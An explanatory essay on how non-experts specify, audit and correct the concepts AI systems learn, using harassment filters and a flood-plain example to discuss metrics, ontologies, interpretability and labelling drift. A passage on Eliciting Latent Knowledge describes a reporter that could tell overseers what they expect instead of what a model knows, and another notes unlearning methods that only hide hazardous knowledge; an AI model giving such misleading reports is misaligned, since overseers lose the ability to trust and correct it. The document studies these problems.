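# How non-experts specify, inspect and correct the concepts an AI system is trained on

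## What it means to specify or audit a concept, and who counts as a non-expert

AI systems sort things into categories. A spam filter sorts email, a diagnostic program sorts photographs of skin, and a moderation system sorts the comments under a news article. Someone has to decide what each category covers, and the people who know best are often not the ones building the system. A hydrologist knows what counts as a flood plain, and someone who has received abusive messages for years knows things about harassment that a programmer may never have had to learn. Few of these people have studied formal logic, which engineers use to write rules a machine can reason with, or machine learning, in which a program learns a category from data.

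Researchers in several fields have built tools to close that gap. Some tools let people write concepts as rules, some let them teach a program with examples, and others show what a trained model has learned. How well the tools work in studies depends heavily on who the participants are.

### One concept, three tasks

A woman who runs a political video channel might want a system to recognise harassing comments so that it can hide them from her viewers. She has to say what counts as harassing (specifying), find out what the system treats as harassing (inspecting), and change the system where the two differ (correcting).

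Specifying a concept is hard partly because people disagree about what the word for it covers. In *Crossing the Line* (January 2018), Pew Research Center gave Americans a story about David, whose private argument with a friend leaks and escalates, and asked which steps were harassment. The threats at the end counted as harassment for 85%, and unkind messages from strangers for 72%, but respondents split almost evenly over the friend who forwarded the private conversation (48%). In a second story, about Julie, 43% called the unkind messages harassment, but only 20% thought the platform should have stepped in. A channel owner could easily miss that "comments that harass" and "comments to hide" are separate concepts, and she needs to know which one she is specifying.

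Published definitions don't always help much. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes OpenAI's moderation service, which defines harassment as "content that expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". This tells readers little unless they already know what harassing language is. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the manual for a model that classifies text under whatever written policy its user supplies, is more demanding. It calls for instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short examples near the boundary. It also warns against words like "generally" and "usually".

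Inspecting a concept is a separate task from specifying it, because the concept a system uses can differ from the written one. An audit checks whether a system's concepts or objectives are the intended ones. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for "toxicity". It launched in 2017 and will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw told the public that a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with the instructions for the people who labelled the training data. The instructions used "or" instead of "and", so labellers could mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone, and the model learned from their labels. Someone who had read only the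 definition would not have expected the model to flag a blunt comment that drives nobody away, or the sentence "I am a gay man", which received toxic scores in Jigsaw's own early tests.

Correcting a concept has not been easy in the experiments so far. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) put 37 people with no programming experience in almost the same position as this channel owner. Each participant built comment filters in three ways: by labelling examples, by writing rules and by prompting a language model. One pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the filter still let it through. Another could not work out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, since superseded, so newer models may not make these particular mistakes.

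Chance and Chang ran eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed, and compared the output with the judgement of people from those communities. Where a system took its policy from the prompt, they added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. These models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind the current ones. Even so, a better-sounding explanation doesn't prove that the channel owner's correction worked. To check, she has to run the filter again on comments for which she knows the right answer.

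### The terms

A *concept* is a category or property, such as "harassing comment", that a person or a system uses to sort things. A *representation* is the form in which a system stores a concept. For the channel owner's filter, that could be a page of written rules or a long array of numbers inside a model, set during training.

An *ontology* is a hand-written, machine-readable list of concepts with their relations and rules. One might list comments, threats, insults and users, and state how they are related. A *class* is a kind of thing, such as "harassing comment", and an *instance* is one particular thing, such as a harassing comment that a viewer posted last Tuesday. An *axiom* is a statement in an ontology that the system treats as true, such as "every comment that threatens violence is a harassing comment".

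From that axiom and the statement that Tuesday's comment threatens violence, a program can derive that the comment is harassing, and it can display the two statements behind the conclusion. It will also derive, with equally valid logic, that a viewer's joke about killing her brother for spoiling the ending is harassing, if somebody has entered the joke as a threat.

A *classifier* is a program that decides whether an item falls under a concept. For example, the channel owner's filter takes in a comment and returns "harassing" or "not harassing". A *specification* is a statement, in ordinary or formal language, of what a system must do or avoid, such as "hide every harassing comment and no others". The difficulty in applying this specification is deciding which comments count as harassing.

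### Scoring a filter on 100 comments

Suppose the channel owner labels 100 comments, 35 as harassing and 65 as harmless. (Participants in Wang and colleagues' study also labelled 100 comments each, and on average they wanted to remove 35 and keep 65.) She then tries two filters, both made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing, hidden | 21 | 28 |
| Harassing, missed | 14 | 7 |
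| Harmless, hidden | 9 | 16 |
| Harmless, left alone | 56 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Precision | 70% | 64% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of all comments that the filter gets right, which for filter A is 21 plus 56 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right. Filter A hid 30 comments and 21 of them were harassing, so its precision is 70%. Recall is the share of right items that the filter flags: 21 of the 35 harassing comments, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

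F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it lies nearer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would, so a filter cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

Filter B catches seven more harassing comments than filter A but also hides seven more harmless ones, so the two have the same accuracy. Accuracy can also make a poor filter look good when one category is larger. Here, a filter that hides nothing would score 65%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. The average accuracy of their three kinds of filter differed by less than half a percentage point, but recall was 20 to 23 points higher for the filters that participants made by prompting. Which filter is better depends on whether the owner minds abuse more than she minds silencing a harmless viewer.

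These numbers all measure agreement with one set of labels. In Wang and colleagues' study, 75% of participants or fewer agreed with the majority verdict on half of the comments, so another person's labels would have given the same filter different scores. For this reason, *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats harmfulness as dependent on the user, and found that a moderation system with information about the individual user outperformed a single universal standard.

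### A good filter for the wrong concept

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, can fail when a specification relies on a faulty concept. A system can then score well, or even meet the specification exactly, and still do harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want mathematical guarantees that AI systems meet a safety specification, but they warn of a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend.

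Perspective API shows how such an error can affect both the training and the evaluation of a language model. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 that used it to help evaluate language models. It flagged some kinds of text too often, including reclaimed slurs. If a developer uses it both to filter the data and to grade the finished model, the grade cannot reveal the error, because the same mistaken concept shaped both the data and the grade.

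Someone outside that loop, often a user, has to notice the problem. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos et al., 2021) describes a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, but learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon et al., 2022), 17 people without technical training used a tool to audit a widely used toxicity model. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention, including veiled hate that the model missed.

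Engineers can notice faults too. Jigsaw's own staff, for example, published the "gay man" failure. Shen and colleagues chose their cases because users had spotted a problem, so the cases don't show how many faults users miss.

### Who the non-experts are

Studies use "non-expert" for at least three groups of people. Lay people have no training in the subject matter, formal logic or machine learning. Domain experts, such as a lawyer who handles harassment cases, know the subject but have no training in formal logic or machine learning. Newly trained users have had some instruction in a particular tool, perhaps an hour-long tutorial or a course of a few days. These groups can overlap. If the lawyer takes a course in an ontology editor, she becomes a newly trained user and is still an expert in the law.

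Published papers do not follow this scheme when they label people experts or non-experts. *DuetML* (2024) tested "non-experts" who had no experience of AI or machine learning. *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (2023) defines a "non-ML expert" as someone who builds machine-learning solutions without formal training in the field, which excludes lay people. The term "expert" is used just as loosely. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems and found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for the experts or non-experts in them. One of the reviewed publications described the three graduate students and one undergraduate who evaluated its system as "experts in biology".

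Díaz and Smith also found that researchers rarely seek knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. That is a serious omission for a concept like harassment, because credentials don't show who has experienced it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

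The channel owner is a lay person by training, but she is the only authority on what she wants to hide. Wang and colleagues therefore treated each participant's own labels as the correct answers in their experiment. Participants could fail to convey their concept, but they could hardly be wrong about it. If they had been teaching a system to recognise flood plains, they would also have made errors because they didn't know the subject, and their success with comments doesn't show how large those extra errors would be.

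Knowledge of the subject also changes how people use a system's explanations. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), non-specialists took the explanations as a source of knowledge, while experts checked them against what they already knew. A person can catch a wrong concept only by checking it in this way. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested 96 people on explanations of how a program had classified handwritten digits. When the digits were Kannada numerals instead of familiar ones, response times changed sharply, as did people's views of whether the program was correct and whether the explanation helped.

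Motivation also differs between the groups. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked at why studies disagree about automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's recommendation over one's own judgement. Nine studies had found the bias, and five of those had recruited paid crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that did not find it had all given domain experts a task from their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the crowd workers had no reason to check the recommendations. If so, studies of crowd workers may overstate the risk of automation bias among doctors, and the difference between the groups would be due to effort as much as expertise.

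Experts and non-experts can be hard to compare even within one project. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested medical staff with dermatology expertise on skin disease and lay people on the card game blackjack, so any difference between the groups could come from the task. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) avoided this by using bird identification for all 24 participants. It sorted them separately by knowledge of birds and knowledge of machine learning, but each of the four resulting groups had only six people, and the sorting relied on self-reported knowledge.

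## How hand-written and learned representations differ for the person reading them

A hydrologist who wants a planning system to recognise flood plains may have to read the concept either as a rule that a colleague typed into an ontology or as a set of numbers inside a trained network, usually with a label that somebody attached afterwards. The rule is far easier to read, but rules exist only for concepts that somebody has had time to write down.

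### "Flood plain" as a rule and as a direction

In an ontology, the main axiom might look like this:

FloodPlain(x) ↔ Land(x) ∧ ∃r [River(r) ∧ Borders(x, r) ∧ FloodChance(x, r) ≥ 0.01]

In English, something is a flood plain if and only if it is land bordering a river that has at least a 1% chance of flooding it in any year. A second axiom might be that every building plot on a flood plain needs a flood assessment.

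In a trained network the concept is harder to locate. A network passes its input through layers of small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses an imaginary AI with three neurons to explain a simple way of finding a concept. A researcher has the AI process cats in various contexts and averages each neuron's activations, getting, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is one axis of a space, these averages mark a point, and the line from zero to that point gives the AI's "cat" direction.

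Turning a direction into a classifier takes one more step. The program multiplies each activation in h by the matching number in the direction v, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total reaches a threshold t:

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ ≥ t

Suppose a three-neuron network processes survey reports and represents "flood plain" as the direction (0.6, −0.2, 0.7), with a threshold of 0.75. The table shows the outputs of the rule and the network for four invented sites.

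| Site | Survey record | Written rule | Activations | Score | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Meadow | Borders a river; 2% yearly flood chance | Flood plain | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.08 | Flood plain |
| Wall Field | Borders a river, behind an embankment; 0.3% | Not a flood plain | 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.97 | Flood plain |
| Canal Yard | Borders a canal and no river | Not a flood plain | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.64 | Not a flood plain |
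| Long Reach | Borders a river; nobody has measured flooding | No answer | 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.73 | Not a flood plain |

The rule and the network classify Wall Field differently. A geologist would probably call it a flood plain, because the river laid down the soil, while a planner who cares about the risk to houses might not. The hydrologist can see that the rule excludes the field because 0.3% is less than 1%. She can't find a comparable reason in the three activations, and a real network has thousands in each layer.

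### Names, edits and gaps

A person chose the name "FloodPlain", and the program doesn't use its meaning. If the hydrologist renamed the class "C417", every deduction would stay the same. The name can mislead readers because they associate it with facts that no axiom contains, such as that flood plains are often fertile. But the hydrologist can print out the axioms and see exactly what information the program has.

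A learned concept has no name until a person or another AI model looks at the inputs that produce high activations and proposes one. The Astral Codex Ten guide describes researchers who found a combination of neurons in a small 512-neuron AI that seemed to represent "God". A feature with such a label might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God.

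An edit to the rule has consequences that the program works out by itself. If the hydrologist lowers the limit from 1% to 0.1%, Wall Field becomes a flood plain and every building plot on it needs an assessment. If another axiom forbids schools on flood plains and the records put a school on Wall Field, the program can report the contradiction. A mistaken edit spreads just as far, of course. (The mistakes people make in ontology editors come later.)

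Lowering the network's threshold from 0.75 to 0.7 reclassifies Long Reach as a flood plain and changes nothing else. If the classifier sits on top of a language model, the model will answer questions about Long Reach exactly as before. Changing the model's own behaviour means changing activations or weights, and the effects are harder to foresee. Anthropic's researchers once boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside their model Claude. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model then brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the boost. Editing "bridge" in an ontology does not carry this risk of affecting unrelated answers.

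Small edits can also do too little. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

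Long Reach shows how differently hand-written and learned representations handle missing facts. Many ontology languages treat a missing fact as unknown, so the program returns no answer, and the hydrologist can trace the lack of an answer to a missing flood measurement. The network returns 0.73, which looks like a near miss, but it would return a number even for unrelated input.

### Exceptions and vague cases

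Suppose the planners decide to exempt all land behind embankments. In classical logic, adding a statement never cancels an earlier conclusion, so the definition's author cannot append "except behind embankments" as a new statement. She has to edit the definition itself, and do so again for the next exception. Some rule languages support defaults with exceptions, but this makes it harder to predict what a new rule will do.

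Vagueness is harder to fix. The rule excludes a field with a 0.99% chance of flooding from the category of flood plains as completely as it excludes a mountaintop. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, describe a similar problem in biomedicine. A drug may raise or lower the activity of a gene depending on the context, and much medical knowledge is not established fact, but existing reasoning programs cannot handle the varying degrees of certainty that a practitioner would want to use. Ordinary words also cause problems, as Chaudhri and colleagues show by comparing "the bottle contains wine" with "the wine contains alcohol". People use the surrounding words to distinguish the two kinds of containing, but formal theories of common sense have no similar mechanism.

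Learned representations handle this much better. A network's activations depend on the whole input, so "contains" can have a different effect in each sentence, and a doubtful field can get a middling score. But someone would have to compare the scores with what happened at many other sites before the hydrologist could read 0.73 as a 73% chance that Long Reach is a flood plain, or as a 73% chance that it will flood.

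### The cost of coverage

The best-known large-scale attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat founded in 1984 and which still continues. Its staff have entered facts such as "water falls out of an upside-down cup" in a formal language. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates that the work has taken over 1,000 person-years across more than 35 years.

In 1995 Lenat asked how far users would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday common sense, and answered: "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." Chaudhri and colleagues think the question is still not conclusively settled. They acknowledge that many of the uses Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including machine translation and grammar correction, have advanced a great deal, largely through neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs. For those uses, at least, it seems users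 could get very far without Cyc.

Training gives a network millions of concepts that nobody wrote by hand, too many for a person to check one by one. In 2024 Anthropic trained programs to pick out up to 34 million features, or recurring patterns of activation, from one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 570,000 hours, or more than 300 working years. Researchers have therefore handed much of the labelling to other AI models, so the label a person reads may be one model's guess about what a feature in another model represents.

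### The matching problem

Suppose researchers tell a hydrologist that they have found the "flood plain" direction in a large model. They show her the hundred texts that score highest on it, and all of them are about flood plains. She still cannot be sure whether the direction represents land that floods or land that surveyors have classed as flood plain. The two coincide in almost every text, so the label fits both. But in a valley that no surveyor has visited, land can flood without having been classed as flood plain, and that may be where she needs the system.

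John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that this difficulty arises because people's goals are about variables in their own picture of the world, such as safe homes and healthy rivers. Few people have goals about pixels or molecules. To give a machine the goal of a healthy river, someone has to identify what in the machine's model corresponds to that variable, and there may be nothing that does. A program that forecasts the water level for every square metre of a valley might not include the category "flood plain".

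In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) asked whether a system could be trained to translate an AI's internal state into terms people understand. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through cameras. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the AI's internal state may reflect the theft while the cameras still show the diamond in its place. The paper proposes training a "reporter", an add-on that takes in the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

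In the flood-plain example, the hydrologist trains a reporter on sites where she is confident of the answer. One possible reporter reads off whether the land floods according to the model's internal state. Another works out what a hydrologist would conclude from the survey and gives that answer. The two agree on every training site because she picked sites she could judge correctly. They differ only where she would be wrong, and she has no labels there, so adding more labels of the same kind does not help.

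Christiano and colleagues considered several rules for choosing between reporters, such as favouring the one that is simpler or needs less computation, and described cases in which each rule would still pick the wrong reporter. However, they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and a critic can fairly say that real models may be easier to handle than the worst case.

A more hopeful reply is that the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others. On the "natural abstractions" view, which Wentworth has developed, a good high-level concept captures the information that many low-level parts share. For example, once you know that an area is a flood plain, you can predict a lot about its soil, slope and plants. If so, a capable model should arrive at much the same concept as people, because it learns from the same world. This is plausible for the geologist's concept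 of a flood plain but much less so for the planner's, since no fact about rivers makes 1% a better limit than 2%.

The hydrologist can also test a proposed match by changing the activation. If raising the "flood plain" activation makes the model predict wetter soil and costlier insurance, that is some evidence for the label. But a model that had only learned what surveyors write could respond the same way, so she would still want to test it on some sites where she knows the surveyors were wrong.

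### Can people read single neurons?

Matching would be easier if each neuron stood for one thing. For years, most researchers in the field believed that many neurons did not. They had found "polysemantic" neurons, which responded to seemingly unrelated inputs. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In a toy example from the Astral Codex Ten guide, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 might mean chair, and 2 and 3 might mean bread, so someone who looks only at neuron 1 can't tell cat from chair.

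Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the combinations into features with one meaning each. The "God" feature came from this work. By 2024 and 2025 much of the enthusiasm had faded, partly because different teams mapped the same AI and reported different results. Sparse autoencoders can also find features that seem to have a clear meaning in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores often don't distinguish these networks from trained ones.

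Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the older view. He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

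Cammarata's evidence for language models is more tentative. His team divided each neuron's activation into two "poles", one positive and one negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, they estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that many odd combinations arise because a neuron develops offshoots of its earlier function during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

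How much this helps depends on what counts as a single meaning, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one meaning or three. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

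The reported increase in interpretable neurons is also hard to assess. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the same model. The network has not changed, so the difference must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly, though he considers the work an important update.

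Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen3.6 that sends each piece of text through selected groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept.

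The 95% figure is less reassuring for the hydrologist than it sounds, because random text rarely mentions rivers. A neuron that responds to any kind of flooding could be labelled "flood plain" and still do well on such a test. She would need passages about burst pipes and storm surges to check for this. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues more broadly that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in new situations, and asks for tests on gibberish and on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

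A person may also have more neurons to read in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or part of one), though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in that family.

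Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that activate it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each fact is still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

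*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's workings as sparse autoencoders do. Together, these results make it hard to argue that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures, but they are much weaker evidence that a person can find her own concepts in a network. A neuron for V shapes may be easy to interpret without being a neuron for cats or cars, and several neurons, such as those for silt, low ground and insurance, could similarly represent "flood plain" jointly. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries such interpretations may be incomplete, since a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another one.

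Shone and Dunlap's second study gives some idea of how useful labels are to a user in practice. They selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same holds for flood plains, a hydrologist with many labelled reports should probably train a classifier and use the neurons to investigate its mistakes.

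### Proposals to combine the two forms

Byrnes would like to use something like Cyc as a dictionary for learned models. He pictures an interpretability tool that links readable concepts to a network's internal variables. In *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, he calls for an open, comprehensive and clearly labelled body of knowledge to supply the concepts, and for a program that matches its entries with variables in a language model. He expects the match to be fuzzy, with several variables for one entry and several entries for one variable, and says he has no idea whether it would work.

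Byrnes suggests using the Cyc knowledge base rather than plain English for the readable side because English words are ambiguous. Cyc, as he understands it, has a separate symbol for each sense of a word, so the geologist's and the planner's senses of "flood plain" could have different entries. After linking the entries to a model's variables, one could check the links by testing whether the model is consistent with the millions of facts in Cyc. A cluster of failures would show where the links are wrong.

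This check should catch crude errors, but it does not solve the matching problem. Cyc contains what people believe, so a variable that tracks human opinion would pass the test as easily as one that tracks the world. When Byrnes first suggested buying Cyc and making it public, commenters objected that language models could already produce much of this knowledge far more cheaply. Byrnes welcomed the idea but doubted that an automatic process would give every entry an unambiguous label. That exchange took place in the days of GPT-3, and in January 2026 he marked the Cyc post as badly outdated and pointed readers to a revised version.

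Thane Ruthenis wants to avoid the dictionary by having a machine produce a readable model from the start. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a process that compresses a vast and varied body of data into the shortest possible description, with length measured in a language people already understand, such as Python. Since repetition adds length, the shortest description should state each regularity once, at the right level, and build later concepts on earlier ones. It could in principle include a neural network, but it would have to list every one of the network's parameters, and Ruthenis expects a shorter description to exist without one.

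He anticipates the objection that researchers have tried symbolic learning for decades with little success. He replies that they searched badly, by moving from one symbolic structure to the next. His process could use any method, including neural networks, as long as its final output was symbolic. Some people think that any advanced model of the world must be a mess, and he answers that people can make sense of their own models of the world.

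That second answer seems weaker to me than the first would suggest is needed.

People can explain only part of what they know. An experienced hydrologist, for example, may recognise a flood plain at a glance but struggle to state the rule she used. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that parts of human world-models may be accessible only through intuition, though he expects all of his own to be understandable.

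The shortest program is often not the clearest one either. Ruthenis expects some loss of clarity and hopes that practical adjustments will reduce it. Even if they do, the result would be hard to read. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. An engineer might manage that with time, but a planning officer would need someone to explain it. The work is also at an early stage. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed, but he has only preliminary ideas about how a program could divide raw data into suitable sets of examples. He adds that a process powerful enough to produce such a model might itself be dangerous.

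Chaudhri and colleagues have a more conventional plan, which came out of a 2025 workshop of over 50 researchers. They want a public successor to Cyc, built from modules that an engineer could install as easily as a Python library. One reason for starting again is that OpenCyc, the open version, contains only a small fraction of the full knowledge base. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it holds, so a flood-plain rule could be labelled with the planning authority that uses it. AI developers could train models on the modules or connect a language model to them for checking.

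The proposal is most convincing for subjects where people already agree on the rules and errors have serious consequences, such as income tax. Another of its examples, that people easily beat chatbots at arithmetic, is out of date. The old obstacles remain for common sense in general. Chaudhri and colleagues attribute some past successes to a few "ontological prodigies" and hope repeatable methods and a community of contributors can take over from them. They also point out that knowledge written in one formal language is hard to move to another, so a hydrologist's careful definition may be of no use in another system.

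## Settling what a concept covers before giving it to a machine

Before a hydrologist can write a rule for flood plains or label sites for a network, she has to decide what she means by the term. She may not have settled this even after using it for twenty years, because most people are sure of a concept's typical cases but not its borderline ones, and they tend to discover this only when a difficult case turns up. If she changes her mind halfway through labelling, the network will learn from a mixture of two concepts. If she has written a rule instead, the program will keep applying her old view.

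### How stable ordinary concepts are

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then asked them again some weeks later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. On borderline items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. They changed their minds about these items up to 22% of the time, according to *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook.

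The wavering is fairly predictable. Hampton reanalysed the same data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the probability of a "yes" rose with an item's typicality, meaning how good an example of the category people judged it to be. Some of the exceptions were items that people didn't know well. This suggests that the hydrologist could look for wavering among the sites she considers poor examples of a flood plain.

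People who share a concept may use different names for it. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A planner could easily search the hydrologist's system for "washland" and find nothing, so the hydrologist should record the other names too.

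It is harder to notice when two people use the same word for different concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them one animal or American politician. Someone assigned "finch", for example, judged whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, then judged 35 other pairs. Each pair appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time. The researchers used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency and favoring fewer groups unless the data supported more. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. They conclude that at least ten to thirty versions of the meaning of a common noun exist in the population.

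A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar numbers. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. These are differences in what people associate with an animal. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful could still pick out exactly the same seals, so the count is not the number of competing definitions.

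The paper reports that two people picked at random agreed on 50% of the similarity questions, which is hard to interpret. If a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half and equals one half only when people split evenly. Some questions produced near-unanimous answers, so the average for random pairs should have been above 50%.

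The finding about overconfidence matters more for someone writing a definition. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically guessed about two thirds, even when almost nobody agreed. Colleagues who draft a definition together may therefore never discover that they mean different things unless each labels the same difficult cases alone.

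### Labelling changes the concept

The students in 1978 had little reason to revise their idea of furniture between sessions, but people who label data for a machine see cases they had never considered, which gives them a reason to revise their concepts. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this revision "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*.

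In a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), Saleema Amershi, one of the researchers, reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average. For six of the nine, the labels changed significantly on a test of symmetry. Random mistakes should move about as many pages into a category as out of it, so these six had probably changed their idea of what the concept covered, despite their expertise in machine learning.

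In an ordinary labelling tool, someone sorting pages into "cat" and "not cat" has to put a page about lions in one pile or the other, and may later forget that it was a hard decision. Structured labelling lets her make named groups within each pile, such as "lions" or "cat posters". If she changes her mind about lions, she can move the whole group at once. An assisted version also recommends groups for new items. People revised their labels more often with these tools, and their final labels were more consistent.

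The same thing happens when people grade the output of an AI system. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners experienced in building products on language models. A model extracted well-known names from tweets, and the participants marked its outputs good or bad so that a tool called EvalGen could select automatic checks that matched their grades. Shankar and colleagues used the term "criteria drift" to describe how participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading.

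Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

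Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, since criteria depend on the outputs people happen to see. That may be too pessimistic, because the sessions lasted between 45 and 75 minutes and most participants were grading a task that was not their own, so they had little time or motive to settle anything. A more worrying possibility is that some of the drift came from people getting used to the faults of GPT-3.5, the model they were grading, rather than realising what mattered to them. We can't tell from the grades which of these led people to relax the proper-noun rule.

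### From borderline cases to a written definition

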